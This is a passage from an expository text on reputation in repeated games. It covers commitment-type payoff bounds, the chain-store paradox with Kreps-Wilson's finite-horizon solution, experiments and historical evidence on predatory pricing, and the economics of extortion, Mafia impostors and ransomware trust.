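| Prior probability that he always fights | Most refusals | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | below 0 | 1.19 | 1.91 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 6 | below 0 | 0.59 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| One in a million | 19 | below 0 | below 0 | 1.48 | 1.94 |

Making the prior ten thousand times smaller raises the limit on refusals by only 13, because the limit depends on the prior's logarithm. Wolitzky points out that the guarantee can hold even when the probability of the commitment type is much smaller than 1 − δ. For any fixed δ, though, the guarantee disappears as the prior goes to zero.

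### What the guarantee means for the opponents

In the product-choice game, the Stackelberg action is high effort, and customers again refuse to trust the firm only when they expect high effort with probability 1/2 or less. If they start with a 1% belief that the firm is a type that always makes high effort, a firm that copies this type meets at most six customers who don't trust it. It gets 0 from each of them and 2 from every other customer, so its discounted average payoff is at least 2δ⁶, or 1.88 at δ = 0.99. Permanent withdrawal of trust gives the firm a payoff of 1, so it can't be an equilibrium once δ is above about 0.89.

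The proof uses the opponents' payoffs only to work out what they will do. The long-lived player gets nearly what it could earn by publicly committing to a course of action, whether that is honest service or smashing windows. In the tribute game, the theorem shows that a small doubt about the player's type helps sustain exploitation by ruling out the equilibrium shopkeepers would like best, in which nobody pays. In the product-choice game, the same doubt helps sustain trade by ruling out withdrawal, which is bad for both sides.

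The guarantee also determines behaviour more closely in some games than in others. The racketeer gets at most 2 in any round, and only when the shopkeeper pays. To average 1.82, he must collect in at least 91% of rounds, weighted by his discount factor. A patient racketeer's opponents therefore get payoffs near the floor in every equilibrium.

A firm can earn its payoff of 2 in more than one way. Honest trade is still an equilibrium when customers are unsure of the firm's type, and Mailath uses it to show that customers may never learn much about that type. Suppose they assign a 1% probability to a committed type that always makes high effort, 9% to a type that always makes low effort, and 90% to the normal type. One round of high effort rules out the low-effort type and raises the firm's reputation, the probability that it is the committed type, to 1/91, or about 1.1%. It stays there because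 the normal type behaves like the committed one from then on. Customers trust the firm because they expect high effort from both types.

The equilibrium in which the firm chooses its effort by a private coin toss also survives, with a small change. Suppose customers assign probability 1% to the high-effort type and 99% to the normal type. At first, the normal firm chooses high effort slightly less than half the time, so that customers, allowing for both types, expect high effort with probability exactly one half. They react to past effort as they did when they knew the firm's type. The firm's first low effort reveals that it is normal, and play then follows the original equilibrium. The firm still earns 2, which satisfies the theorem, while customers of a normal firm get only about 1.5 on average. The theorem's guarantee to the firm therefore doesn't determine whether customers are treated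 well or badly.

### When customers see only the results

Counting surprises fails when customers see only whether meals are good, because a hard-working kitchen sometimes serves a bad one and its reputation falls. Levine and Fudenberg extended their theorem to this case in 1992. In Mailath's statement, for any small probability η there is a number *K*, which again doesn't depend on δ, such that the normal type's payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least

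(1 − η)δᴷ*u*\* + (1 − (1 − η)δᴷ)*m*,

where *m* is its lowest payoff in the stage game. Except with probability η, a firm that always works hard meets at most *K* customers who don't trust it. The result requires signals that distinguish the firm's actions statistically, so that different mixtures of effort produce different frequencies of good meals. It also covers commitments to randomise, since each action an opponent sees is a noisy signal of the odds behind it, and a firm with the right type in the prior can secure close to 5/2.

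The original proof relied on advanced results about how beliefs evolve under random evidence. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, found a shorter route through relative entropy, a measure of how badly someone forecasts. If outcomes really follow the probabilities *p*(*x*) and an observer forecasts them with *r*(*x*), the relative entropy is

Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*r*(*x*)).

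It is 0 when the forecast is right and positive otherwise.

Mailath and Samuelson present the argument in three steps. First, customers' forecast of the whole sequence of meals is an average over the firm's possible types, with weight μ₀ on the committed type. They therefore give every sequence at least μ₀ times its probability under the committed type, so the relative entropy of that type's distribution with respect to their forecast is at most log(1/μ₀), however long the sequence. Second, this relative entropy equals the sum of the expected errors in forecasting one meal at a time, so that sum has the same bound. Third, a customer who refuses to trust a hard-working kitchen makes a forecast error of at least some size *e*, so the expected number of such customers is at most log(1/μ₀)/*e*.

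When customers can see effort, a customer refuses only if she gives high effort a probability of 1/2 or less, and *e* is log 2. A prior of 1% gives an average of at most 6.64 refusals, the same figure as before. When they see only meals, *e* is smaller and they take longer to learn. Since the firm gets 0 from a customer who refuses and 2 from one who trusts, it can count on

2(1 − (1 − δ) log(1/μ₀)/*e*).

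The table applies this formula with a prior of 1%. "None" means the result is below 1, the payoff the firm can always get by choosing low effort.

| Good meals after high / low effort | Best payoff if customers know the firm is normal | Refusals, at most, on average | Guarantee at δ = 0.99 | Guarantee at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers see effort | 2 | 6.6 | 1.87 | 1.99 |
| 90% / 50% | 1.75 | 40 | 1.21 | 1.92 |
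| 67% / 33% | 1 | 81 | none | 1.84 |
| 70% / 50% | 1 | 213 | none | 1.57 |

Noise weakens the guarantee at any given level of patience, but it can make reputation more valuable. In the last two rows, customers who know the firm is normal never trust it, whatever its discount factor. If they instead believe there is a 1% chance that it is committed to high effort, a patient enough firm earns close to 2. Mailath and Samuelson make this comparison for the 67% / 33% case. The firm's reputation eventually fades under such noise, but slowly enough to leave the guarantee intact.

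### Reputations that nobody can observe

The simplest version of the theorem doesn't cover the chain-store game, because the opponent moves first. Levine and Fudenberg note that when the two sides don't move at once, different strategies can look the same to observers, and the result needs modifying. For example, a shopkeeper who pays never finds out whether the racketeer would have fought. This doesn't hurt the racketeer, because his willingness to fight goes unobserved only when shopkeepers pay, which is what he wants, and every refusal gives him a chance to show that he fights.

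A firm can fail to build a reputation when customers are able to avoid buying from it. In a purchase game that Mailath and Samuelson describe, a customer first decides whether to buy. If she doesn't, both sides get 0. If she buys, high effort gives each side 1, while low effort gives the firm 2 and the customer −1. The firm would like to commit to high effort and earn 1. But even if customers assign some probability to the firm being committed to high effort, there is an equilibrium in which none of them buy and the firm gets 0. Because no one buys, customers never observe the firm's effort, and its reputation doesn't change.

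In the product-choice game, by contrast, distrustful customers still buy the cheaper product, and later customers learn how much effort the firm made. The guarantee for honest trade depends on later customers learning this even when earlier ones were distrustful, whereas a reputation for violence becomes visible exactly when someone resists. Both guarantees also need the game to last, and *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that a game that players can end may stop before the surprises run out.

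Wolitzky also notes that diners may care about a cook's skill as well as the cook's effort, and a long record of hard work may lead them to expect more hard work without convincing them that the cook is any good. The economist Harry Pei showed in 2020 that the guarantee can fail when opponents care about the long-lived player's type as well as its actions. The guarantee still holds in a version of the product-choice game in which hard work is also a sign of skill.

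### Choosing the types to suit the answer

The theorem depends on which types opponents think are possible. If shopkeepers give zero probability to the racketeer being a type who always fights, no number of fights will give him that reputation. A more general objection is that theorists can get the result they want by choosing which commitment types to include in the model.

Fudenberg and Maskin made this objection precise in 1986. They showed that in games with a known last round and only long-lived players, a small probability of a suitably designed "crazy" type can support almost any payoffs above the players' minmax levels.

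In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual cheating gives each 0, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. If both players are known to be normal, they cheat in every round, by reasoning backwards from the last. This changes if each player has a 1% chance of being a type that cooperates until somebody cheats and always cheats after that. With *n* rounds left, a normal player who cheats gets at most 3 now and 0 afterwards. A player who cooperates until the other cheats gets 2*n* if the other is that type, and at worst −1 followed by zeros if not, which is at least 0.02*n* − 0.99 on average. Cooperation is therefore better whenever 200 or more rounds remain. In a game of 20,000 rounds, both players cooperate in at least 99% of them.

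A different crazy type can also support an unequal pattern. Suppose its fixed rule is that one player cheats in every third round while the other always cooperates, and both cheat permanently if anyone breaks the pattern. The favoured player then averages about 2.33 and the other about 1. Fudenberg and Maskin conclude that a theorist can recover the whole range of the folk theorem by varying the form of craziness, even if its probability is arbitrarily small.

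Wolitzky replies that these results depend on a prior tailored to one payoff. The 1989 theorem holds for any prior that includes the Stackelberg type, even if the other types are numerous, strange and much more probable. Suppose shopkeepers think there is a 30% chance that a racketeer always gives way and a 1% chance that he always fights. If he fights every time, he still meets at most six refusals, because the limit depends only on the 1%.

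This is a good reply for games with short-lived opponents, because each of them cares only about what the long-lived player will do in the current round. A record of fighting is enough for them, whatever they think explains it. A long-lived opponent also has to consider how the other player would later react to a change in its own behaviour, and a record of past actions may not reveal that. Fudenberg and Maskin's result therefore limits what reputation can establish between long-lived players more than it limits the theorem about short-lived ones. The remaining objection is that the prior must contain the right type, but that type needs very little probability if the long-lived player is patient. In the racketeer's table, a probability of one in a million secures him a payoff of 1.94 at δ = 0.999.

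### Opponents who misread the evidence

The noisy version of the theorem assumes that customers know how often a committed kitchen would serve good meals. In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) asks what happens if they are slightly wrong. When a central bank keeps inflation low, people may attribute this to favourable economic conditions, and customers may likewise attribute a kitchen's good record to something other than commitment.

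Vong's leading example uses the product-choice game, in which high effort produces a good meal with probability *p* and low effort does so with probability *q*. Customers understand the normal firm correctly but think a committed firm would serve good meals with probability *p* + ε. A normal firm can produce any long-run frequency from *q* to *p* by varying its effort, but it can't reach *p* + ε. Vong argues that customers will therefore attribute even an excellent record to a normal firm. Under the paper's main theorem, any such error, however small, limits a sufficiently patient firm to the best payoff it could get if customers knew it was normal, which is 1.75 when *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5. The order of limits matters, since the error stays fixed while δ approaches 1 and shrinks only afterward.

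Vong also finds that reputation survives misreading if the signal frequencies customers expect from the committed type are a mixture of those that the long-lived player's separate actions produce (that is, if they lie in the convex hull of those frequencies). The normal type can then match customers' expectations exactly, even though those expectations are wrong. For example, suppose the committed firm makes high effort 51% of the time, and customers think high effort succeeds 91% of the time when the true figure is 90%. They therefore expect good meals 70.91% of the time. A normal firm can match this rate by making high effort about 52.3% of the time, and it keeps nearly all the benefit of its reputation. According to Vong, reputation effects also survive in *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning*, an earlier model in which opponents interpret evidence through simplified analogies.

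The negative theorem, however, conflicts with the entropy argument. Take *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.5, a prior of 1%, and customers who expect a committed kitchen to succeed 91% of the time. Suppose a normal firm works hard in every round. A customer who refuses to trust it must put the probability of a good meal at 0.7 or less. The true rate of 0.9 is much closer to the 0.91 she expects from a committed type than to her forecast, so each such round raises the logarithm of the firm's reputation by at least 0.115 on average. In other rounds, the customers' error can lower the logarithm by at most 0.0006 on average, and only when they expect hard work and trust the firm.

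A reputation can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't keep rising, and in the long run refusals can make up no more than about one round in 200. A very patient firm would therefore average about 1.99 by always working hard, so no equilibrium can hold its payoff to 1.75. The weak point in Vong's proof appears to be a step that bounds the firm's payoff whenever customers lose little on average from their mistakes. Their average loss can be small even if there are rare stretches in which they trust a firm that cheats them every time. The prospect of such a stretch can motivate the firm to serve good meals for a long time, so punishment need not be its only incentive to work.

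The guarantee survives slight errors in customers' expectations, but larger errors weaken it. By the same calculation, a very patient firm is guaranteed about 1.8 if customers expect a committed kitchen to succeed 94% of the time, about 1.1 if they expect 97%, and nothing useful if they expect 98%. Customers who believe that an honest kitchen almost never serves a bad meal will take ordinary bad luck as strong evidence that this one is not honest.

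Reputation can also fail when customers make no errors. Vong describes work by Deb and Ishii (2025) in which the same signal indicates good behaviour in one state of the world and bad behaviour in another. A run of good reviews, for instance, might result from good service or from the firm paying its reviewers. Customers may learn to predict the reviews perfectly and still have no reason to trust the firm.

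## A reputation for retaliation held by the exploiter

The payoff guarantee for a patient player assumes that the game never ends. A threat is harder to sustain when everyone knows which opponent comes last, and the chain-store game is famous for this case. In Reinhard Selten's game, a chain has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The chain earns 5 in a town where the competitor stays out, 2 where the two share the market and 0 where the chain fights.

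In the 20th town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the competitor foresees this and enters. Nothing the chain does in the 19th town can change what happens in the 20th, so it shares there too, and the 19th competitor also enters. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain shares all 20 markets and earns 40. Selten compared this with a cruder plan of fighting every entrant until the last few towns, such as the last three. If that deters the first 17 competitors, the chain earns 91. Even if ten of them enter and the chain fights them all, it earns 41.

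Selten accepted the logic of the first argument but expected well-informed people to act against it, so he called the result a paradox. His own explanation was psychological. He thought people decide by routine, by imagining how events might unfold, or by reasoning, and that someone whose reasoning leads them to accept an argument may still not act on it.

Earlier fights, however many, do not change what the next opponent expects, as in the surrender equilibrium of the endless game. Milgrom and Roberts attribute this to the assumption that everyone is certain of everyone else's payoffs.

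Some kinds of uncertainty about the end date remove Selten's problem, and others don't. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, distinguishes a game that will stop at some unknown date before a fixed deadline from one that has the same chance of stopping after every round. In the first, the longest possible future shrinks as time passes, so reasoning backward from the last round still works. In the second, the future always looks the same, and the game behaves like an endless one. A racketeer whose lease on the street runs out in ten years therefore has Selten's problem, while one who has the same chance of going to prison every month does not.

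### A 1% doubt

Two papers in the same 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* showed that deterrence can work even when the players know which round is the last and reason correctly. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assumed that opponents see a small chance that the chain profits from fighting. Milgrom and Roberts assumed instead that the chain might be following a simple rule of behaviour. In both models, opponents can't rule out that the chain is a type that always fights.

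Suppose the racketeer of the tribute game visits 100 shops and adds up his payoffs without discounting. Shopkeepers initially believe there is a 1% chance that he is the type that always fights. As before, they pay when they think the probability of a fight is above 1/2.

The game is solved backward from the last shop. There, a committed racketeer would retaliate against a refusal but a normal one would not, so the shopkeeper pays if the racketeer's reputation is above 1/2.

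Suppose his reputation is 30% at the second-to-last shop. If shopkeepers expected the normal type to fight every refusal there, the last shopkeeper would still put his reputation at 30% after a fight. She would refuse, so he would have fought for no benefit. If they expected the normal type always to give way, she would conclude from a fight that he was committed and pay him 2, more than the 1 he lost by fighting. Neither expectation can be right, so in equilibrium the normal type randomises.

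The exploiter fights just often enough that a fight raises his reputation to exactly 1/2, where the last shopkeeper is indifferent between paying and refusing. She then pays half the time, which gives him 1 on average. This equals his loss from the fight, so he is willing to randomise. A fight expected with probability φ raises his reputation from μ to μ/φ. Setting μ/φ equal to 1/2 gives φ = 2μ. The second-to-last shopkeeper therefore pays when 2μ is above 1/2, or when μ is above 1/4.

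One shop earlier the same reasoning gives a threshold of 1/8, and each further step back halves it. With *n* shops left, including the current one, a shopkeeper pays if the racketeer's reputation is above

(1/2)ⁿ.

A shopkeeper who pays learns nothing about the racketeer, so the racketeer's reputation stays at 1% as long as everyone pays. Since 1% is between 1/128 and 1/64, everyone pays while seven or more shops remain. The first 94 shopkeepers therefore pay, and the racketeer doesn't fight any of them.

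### The last six shops

The 95th shopkeeper refuses. The table shows the racketeer's outcomes from that point on, assuming that every later shopkeeper also refuses and that he fights every time.

| Shop | Reputation on arrival | What the shopkeeper does | Chance that a refusal leads to a fight | Reputation after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 1% | Pays | 64% | 1/64 |
| 95 | 1% | Refuses | 32% | 1/32 |
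| 96 | 1/32 | Pays half the time | 50% | 1/16 |
| 97 | 1/16 | Pays half the time | 50% | 1/8 |
| 98 | 1/8 | Pays half the time | 50% | 1/4 |
| 99 | 1/4 | Pays half the time | 50% | 1/2 |
| 100 | 1/2 | Pays half the time | 50% | 1 |

The chances of a fight allow for both types of racketeer. A normal racketeer would certainly fight any of the first 93 shopkeepers. At the 95th shop he gives way about 69% of the time, and once he has done so, every remaining shopkeeper refuses and he gives way to all of them. If he fights and the 96th shopkeeper then pays, his reputation stays at 1/32. That is below the 1/16 he needs at the 97th shop, so that shopkeeper certainly refuses.

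The normal racketeer collects 188 from the first 94 shops and expects a net payoff of zero from the last six, for an average of 1.88 per shop. The first 94 shopkeepers get 0 each. Given their beliefs, the last six expect about 0.79 each, so nearly all the exploitation falls on the shopkeepers he visits early.

The number of shops left when deterrence ends depends on the size of the doubt, not on the length of the street. With 1,000 shops and the same 1% doubt, the first 994 pay, leaving six. If the doubt is one in a thousand, deterrence lasts until nine shops remain. As the street gets longer, the racketeer's average payoff approaches 2 for any positive doubt, whereas with no doubt it is 0 for any length. With a 1% doubt, six is also the most refusals he could meet in the endless game, though in the worst case there they came at the start instead of the end.

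Shopkeepers also stop paying sooner when the racketeer demands more. If *b* is the shopkeeper's gain from a successful refusal and a fight still leaves her at −1, the threshold becomes (*b*/(1 + *b*))ⁿ. When *b* is 9, because he asks for much more than the damage he threatens, a 1% reputation protects him only while 44 or more shops remain, so 57 of the 100 pay.

Kreps and Wilson also analyse the case where the long-lived player discounts future payoffs. If he gets a payoff of 2 from each compliant shop, the pattern is the same when the discount factor δ is above 1/2, except that shopkeepers randomise with different probabilities. When δ is below 1/3, the normal racketeer gives way at the first refusal, and shopkeepers pay only if they already think he is more likely than not to be the committed type. When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, deterrence still holds early on, but play near the end is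 more complicated.

### Other equilibria and other doubts

The finite game with a small doubt about payoffs gives a much more definite prediction than the endless game with known payoffs. Kreps and Wilson look for sequential equilibria, in which every player's action is optimal at every point in the game, even points the equilibrium never reaches, given beliefs that fit the equilibrium. A few odd equilibria still meet this requirement.

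In one of these equilibria, two shops are left and shopkeepers believe there is a 2/3 chance that the racketeer is the committed type. The first shopkeeper refuses and both types of racketeer give way, because the last shopkeeper would take a fight as a sign of weakness and refuse. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring that a fight never lower the racketeer's reputation. Except at knife-edge priors, every sequential equilibrium that meets this condition follows the path described above. The condition is plausible for a racketeer, but it is an assumption about how people interpret violence and does not follow from rationality.

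Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result in a richer model, where competitors differ in what they could earn elsewhere. Some would earn so little elsewhere that they would enter even if they were sure of a price war, so fights do occur. If a successful entry is worth 1, a fight is worth 0 and every competitor could earn at least 0.75 by staying out, a chain that always fights faces at most four challenges when the initial doubt is one in a thousand. The limit is nine at one in a million and 14 at one in a billion.

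The doubt can also be about what other players know, rather than about the exploiter's type. In another of their examples, a shopkeeper pays a racketeer although she knows that he would rather not fight, and he knows that she knows. Suppose there are two shops, a fight costs him 0.2 and a payment is worth 1. He can't tell whether the second shopkeeper also knows that he would rather not fight. If she does, she will refuse whatever he has done. If she doesn't, she will pay as long as he has fought every refusal. He thinks the two cases are equally likely, so fighting the first shopkeeper brings him 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, and giving way brings him nothing. The first shopkeeper therefore expects him to fight if she refuses, so she pays.

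Selten's argument therefore requires everybody to know the racketeer's payoffs, to know that everybody else knows them, and so on without limit. Few real streets or markets meet that condition. Kreps and Wilson concede that the prediction now depends on which small doubt the theorist includes in the model. Fudenberg and Maskin later made this objection precise.

### Why victims keep paying

A racketeer loses little by running this kind of racket once people believe in it, because he fights nobody in the first 94 shops and so avoids the losses that make his threat hard to believe. The lack of fighting also makes such rackets hard to detect, since a street where everyone pays may be as quiet as one with no racketeer.

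The fragility of his reputation also helps him. A single concession proves that he is the normal type, and he earns nothing afterward. He therefore has a strong reason to fight early refusals even at a large loss, and shopkeepers know it. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that they built this fragility into their model, and remark that a reputation's power seems to grow with its fragility. In practice, people may forgive a lapse or explain it away. The racketeer could then concede occasionally and keep his reputation, but shopkeepers would have more reason to test him.

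The victims' incentives also help the racketeer, because whoever refuses bears all the risk while later victims get most of the benefit. Suppose 50 more shops lie ahead and all of them will pay unless he backs down now. If the current shopkeeper refuses and he backs down, she gains 1 and the later ones gain 50 between them. If he doesn't, she alone loses 1. She will refuse only if she thinks he is more likely than not to back down. If all 51 could decide together and cared about their total, they would want her to refuse whenever the chance of his backing down was above 1 in 52, or about 2%. Nobody compensates her for taking the risk, so she may pay even when refusing would be better for the group.

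This mismatch makes exploitation more durable when the racketeer's resolve is uncertain, but deterrence doesn't depend on the mismatch. If any of the first 93 shops refuses, the racketeer is certain to fight, and later shopkeepers learn nothing new from the fight. A lone refusal would therefore gain nothing even if all the shopkeepers decided as a single player. Kreps and Wilson note that their equilibrium stays the same if one opponent faces the long-lived player in all the markets, provided the opponent's payoffs are known. This result doesn't cover victims who resist jointly, because joint resistance can change the payoffs.

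Doubt about the victims makes more difference. Some shopkeepers may be so stubborn that they would rather take a beating than pay. If the racketeer suspects that every shopkeeper on a street is like this, a timid one could try to pass for stubborn. Kreps and Wilson find that short-lived opponents hardly ever do so. The first timid opponent nearly always yields, because the benefit of seeming stubborn would go to others. The long-lived player does most of the fighting, because only that player can benefit later from a reputation. There is a substantial chance that it will fight the first few challengers merely to discourage such pretence.

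Scale also favours the exploiter. Milgrom and Roberts show that the value of a reputation for fighting, and the losses a chain will accept to get one, rise with the number of markets still under threat and with the weight the chain puts on later ones. A firm with 500 shops may therefore have good reason to start a ruinous price war that a firm with one shop would have no reason to start.

### Price wars in the laboratory

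Experiments can test the mechanism directly because the experimenter sets the payoffs and sees every decision. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had one monopolist face a series of different entrants over eight periods. "Weak" monopolists earned more in any single period by giving way, while "strong" ones earned more by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought every entrant in the early periods, as reputation theory predicts.

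They did so even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists. If everyone had been certain of the payoffs, backward induction would have ruled this out. The subjects may have suspected one another of enjoying a fight, which would have created the doubt about payoffs that the theory requires. But Jung and colleagues reject several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium and report important departures from sequential equilibrium more generally.

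*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) models short-lived players who learn from experience rather than reasoning backwards from the end of the game. The long-lived player either sees this and teaches them to expect a fight, or is a type that always behaves aggressively. The researchers first used single-round games to measure how common aggressive types were, then fitted the model to 28 sessions of eight-period games, with about 25,000 observations. It did modestly better than a rival equilibrium model in which people make mistakes but avoid those that would lose them a lot. Intimidation apparently works on people who only extrapolate from the past, and it may be easier against them, since they don't ask whether fighting makes sense so close to the end of the game.

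These games leave out most of what makes a real price war difficult. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object that Jung and colleagues simplified the choices so much that little can be learned from the results about actual markets. A monopolist who can only "fight" or "give way" never has to work out which price would drive a rival out, or how long to hold it. Capra and colleagues ran a classroom experiment with several markets in 2000, and incumbents gained a monopoly only some of the time. Bruttel and Glöckner conclude that no design yet reliably produces predatory pricing.

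A threat seems to work better when it costs less to carry out. In *Hunting Unicorns*, Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019) studied a monopolist that could respond to entry by cutting its price while staying above its own costs. With no rule against such cuts, the prospect of them kept entrants away and let the monopolist keep charging monopoly prices. The result supports deterrence but hardly tests the chain-store story, in which the threat deters despite being costly to carry out. Among the remedies they tested, one that Edlin had proposed in 2002 lowered prices before entry and brought in more entrants, but competition after entry was weaker than with no rule.

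### Price wars in the courts and the archives

For decades many economists doubted that firms fight in this way. In 1958 John McGee used the trial record of the Standard Oil case to argue that a large firm cutting prices to ruin a small one loses more than its victim, because it sells more. The victim can borrow to survive, and if it fails, someone else can buy its plant and reopen it. The United States Supreme Court accepted this view and held that predatory schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful".

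Milgrom and Roberts answer that predation may lose money in any single market, as McGee argued, but still be profitable for the firm as a whole. Their model assumes that the firm can never recover the losses from a fight in the market where it takes place. The firm fights to deter potential entrants who are watching from its other markets.

Counts of price wars can't easily decide between these views, because both imply that price wars are rare. On McGee's argument they are unprofitable, and in the reputation model the threat alone is enough. The counts also differ. According to Bolton, Brodley and Riordan's *Predatory Pricing*, Roland Koller examined 23 court cases with adequate records and found seven attempts at predation, four of them successful. A later study by Zerbe and Cooper found predatory pricing in 27 of 40 cases. A successful reputation would lead rivals to settle, sell out or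 give in before anyone sued, and Bolton and colleagues add that both samples omit such rivals.

Better evidence comes from industries where one firm met many rivals in turn. Shipping cartels used "fighting ships", which sailed alongside a newcomer's vessels and charged ruinously low rates. One cartel in the China trade sent empty ships to Hankow to underbid an intruder. A Canadian supermarket chain built new stores close to those of entrants, apparently only to make them lose money. These episodes show that firms sometimes pay to punish rivals, but not that later rivals stayed away as a result.

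The prices a dominant firm pays to buy out its rivals are more revealing, because they reflect the rivals' fear. The American Tobacco Company secretly controlled firms that posed as independents and sold cheaply in a rival's territory until the rival sold out. In 1986 the economist Malcolm Burns estimated what the company had paid for rivals between 1891 and 1906, a period that included the "plug war" of the mid-1890s, part of its campaign to dominate chewing tobacco. It bought the alleged victims of its price-cutting at a discount, and it also paid less for firms that sold out without a fight. The second discount matters for reputation because those owners had suffered no price war and, like the shopkeepers who pay, seem to have given up money to avoid a fight.

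The Sugar Trust, which dominated American sugar refining from 1887, followed a similar pattern. It sold below cost only when the losses were small relative to its size. The clearest effect of this pricing was that the trust could buy entrants and small competitors for less. The evidence that it discouraged new capacity is weaker. A reputation for fighting can therefore be worth having even when some challengers still enter, if it lowers the price of buying them out.

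Governments that face separatists have a similar problem. The political scientist Barbara Walter argued in 2006 that a government with many potential separatist groups has more reason to refuse the first one, because the others are watching. She found that governments with more such groups were less likely to make concessions. This matches Milgrom and Roberts's result that a reputation is worth more when there are more markets to protect, but it doesn't show whether refusing deters anybody. In 2013 Erika Forsberg found no evidence that territorial concessions to one group set off new separatist conflicts. If she is right, some governments are refusing concessions to build a reputation that brings them little. Or governments may concede only where they expect no imitators, which would hide any domino effect. Separatist groups last for many years, so they fit the model of short-lived opponents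 less well than shopkeepers do.

### When the victim must also believe a promise

For extortion to work, the victim has to believe both that refusing will bring punishment and that paying will prevent it. The second belief is needed because the extortionist may take the money and do the damage anyway. The chain store doesn't have this problem, since a competitor who stays out of its market has nothing more to fear from it.

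The tribute game shows how the two beliefs combine. Broken windows cost a shopkeeper 2. Let φ be the probability that the racketeer breaks them if she refuses, and *h* the probability that he breaks them even if she pays. Refusing gives her 1 − 2φ on average and paying gives her −2*h*, so she pays when

φ − *h* ≥ 1/2.

Paying a racketeer is pointless if he punishes everybody or nobody, because payment then makes no difference to how he treats the victim. His promise to spare those who pay is easier to keep than his threat to punish those who refuse, because breaking windows lowers his payoff by 1 and he gains nothing by doing it to people who have paid. He is more tempted to come back the next week and ask them for more than to break their windows.

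A reputation for retaliation also attracts impostors. In Smith and Varese's model of the Mafia, outsiders can demand money in its name but can't punish anyone. Suppose shopkeepers can't tell impostors from real mafiosi, real mafiosi punish every refusal, and nobody harms those who pay. A shopkeeper then pays as long as at least half of the demands are genuine. While impostors make fewer than half of the demands, they profit from the Mafia's reputation without weakening it. But these profits attract more impostors, and once they make half of the demands, shopkeepers become indifferent between paying and refusing, and some start to refuse.

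From then on, the real Mafia has to use violence that it previously only threatened. If shopkeepers pay three times in five, a genuine racketeer averages 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 per shop instead of 2, and two in five of his visits end in a fight. He therefore has good reason to hunt down impostors. A racket may be secure during a long peace and in trouble when violence breaks out.

Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Their difficulty is almost entirely in convincing victims that paying will get the data back. A gang loses nothing by leaving the files locked, so it doesn't need a reputation for toughness to make its threat credible, but it does need a record of returning data to people who pay. In that respect it resembles the firm in the product-choice game more than the racketeer.

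Suppose the data are worth 100 to the victim, who would recover them with probability *q* after paying and *s* without paying, for example from backups. The victim will pay at most 100(*q* − *s*), which is 40 when *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5. If the gang becomes less reliable and *q* falls to 0.6, the maximum falls to 10, so a one-third drop in reliability cuts the maximum ransom by three quarters. Better backups also lower the maximum, because they raise *s*.

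The threshold for honest trade also applies to the gang. If each later victim's trust is worth 9 to the gang and returning the data costs it 1 in staff time, keeping its promise is worthwhile when δ is at least 1/10. If it could instead extract a second payment of 20 from the same victim, δ would have to be at least 20/29, or about 0.69. A gang that can change its name loses less by cheating. If trust in the new name is worth half as much, the threshold rises from 0.69 to about 0.82.

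A ransomware gang can build a reputation for unlocking files after payment, because victims soon find out whether the files open and can tell others. But nobody outside the gang can see whether it has deleted its copy of stolen documents, so keeping that promise earns it no reputation. When Britain's National Crime Agency took over the systems of the gang LockBit in February 2024, it found data from victims who had paid.

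## A reputation for fairness, and how much cheating it leaves room for

The same theorem covers a racketeer, whose best commitment harms his victims, and a firm, whose best commitment serves its customers. The difference comes from what their opponents can refuse. A shopkeeper can refuse to pay the racketeer, but she can't stop him from breaking her windows. A customer in the product-choice game can buy the cheap product instead of the expensive one. If customers had to buy the expensive one, the firm would commit to low effort and get 3 from each of them, and they would get 0. Because they can refuse, the firm gets only 1 by committing to low effort, but 2 by committing to high effort.

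This restraint depends on how willing customers are to refuse, and they keep trusting a firm that is honest just over half the time.

### Honest just over half the time

Suppose the firm makes high effort with probability *p* and customers trust it. The firm gets 3 − *p* on average and a customer gets 3*p*, so lowering *p* by 0.1 brings the firm 0.1 and takes 0.3 from the customer. The mixed Stackelberg payoff is the most the firm can approach by committing to a probability in this way. In Mailath's notation it is

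sup over α₁ of [ min over best responses α₂ to α₁ of u₁(α₁, α₂) ],

which is 5/2 here. No commitment quite reaches it. At *p* = 1/2 customers are indifferent, and the definition assumes that indifferent customers refuse, which would leave the firm with 1/2. At *p* = 0.51 they strictly prefer to trust, and the payoffs are 2.49 for the firm and 1.53 for the customer.

Compared with the benchmark of (2, 3), this is exploitation by breach of trust. A firm that cheats less, and is honest nine times in ten, gets 2.1 and leaves its customers 2.7. It profits from breaking its word, but its customers are still far above the floor. Under the definition, such cases fall somewhere between egalitarian and exploitative.

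The cheating is also wasteful. Each time the firm chooses low effort, it gains 1 and the customer loses 3. If customers could pay a surcharge of 0.5 for guaranteed high effort, the firm and each customer would get 2.5. That is no worse for the firm than cheating half of its customers, and much better for the customers. But prices in the game are fixed, so the firm can collect the extra 0.5 only by cheating.

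Whether a reputation can deliver these payoffs depends on which types customers consider possible. Even if these include the right randomising type, customers learn slowly, because a record of 51% high effort is hard to distinguish from one of 50%. The entropy argument used earlier for noisy meals gives a limit on the number of refusals. The table applies it to a firm that imitates a type to which customers initially assign a 1% probability. "None" again means that the guaranteed payoff is below 1, which the firm can always get.

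| High effort | Firm, if trusted | Customer, if trusting | Refusals, at most, on average | Guarantee at δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3 | 6.6 | 1.87 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
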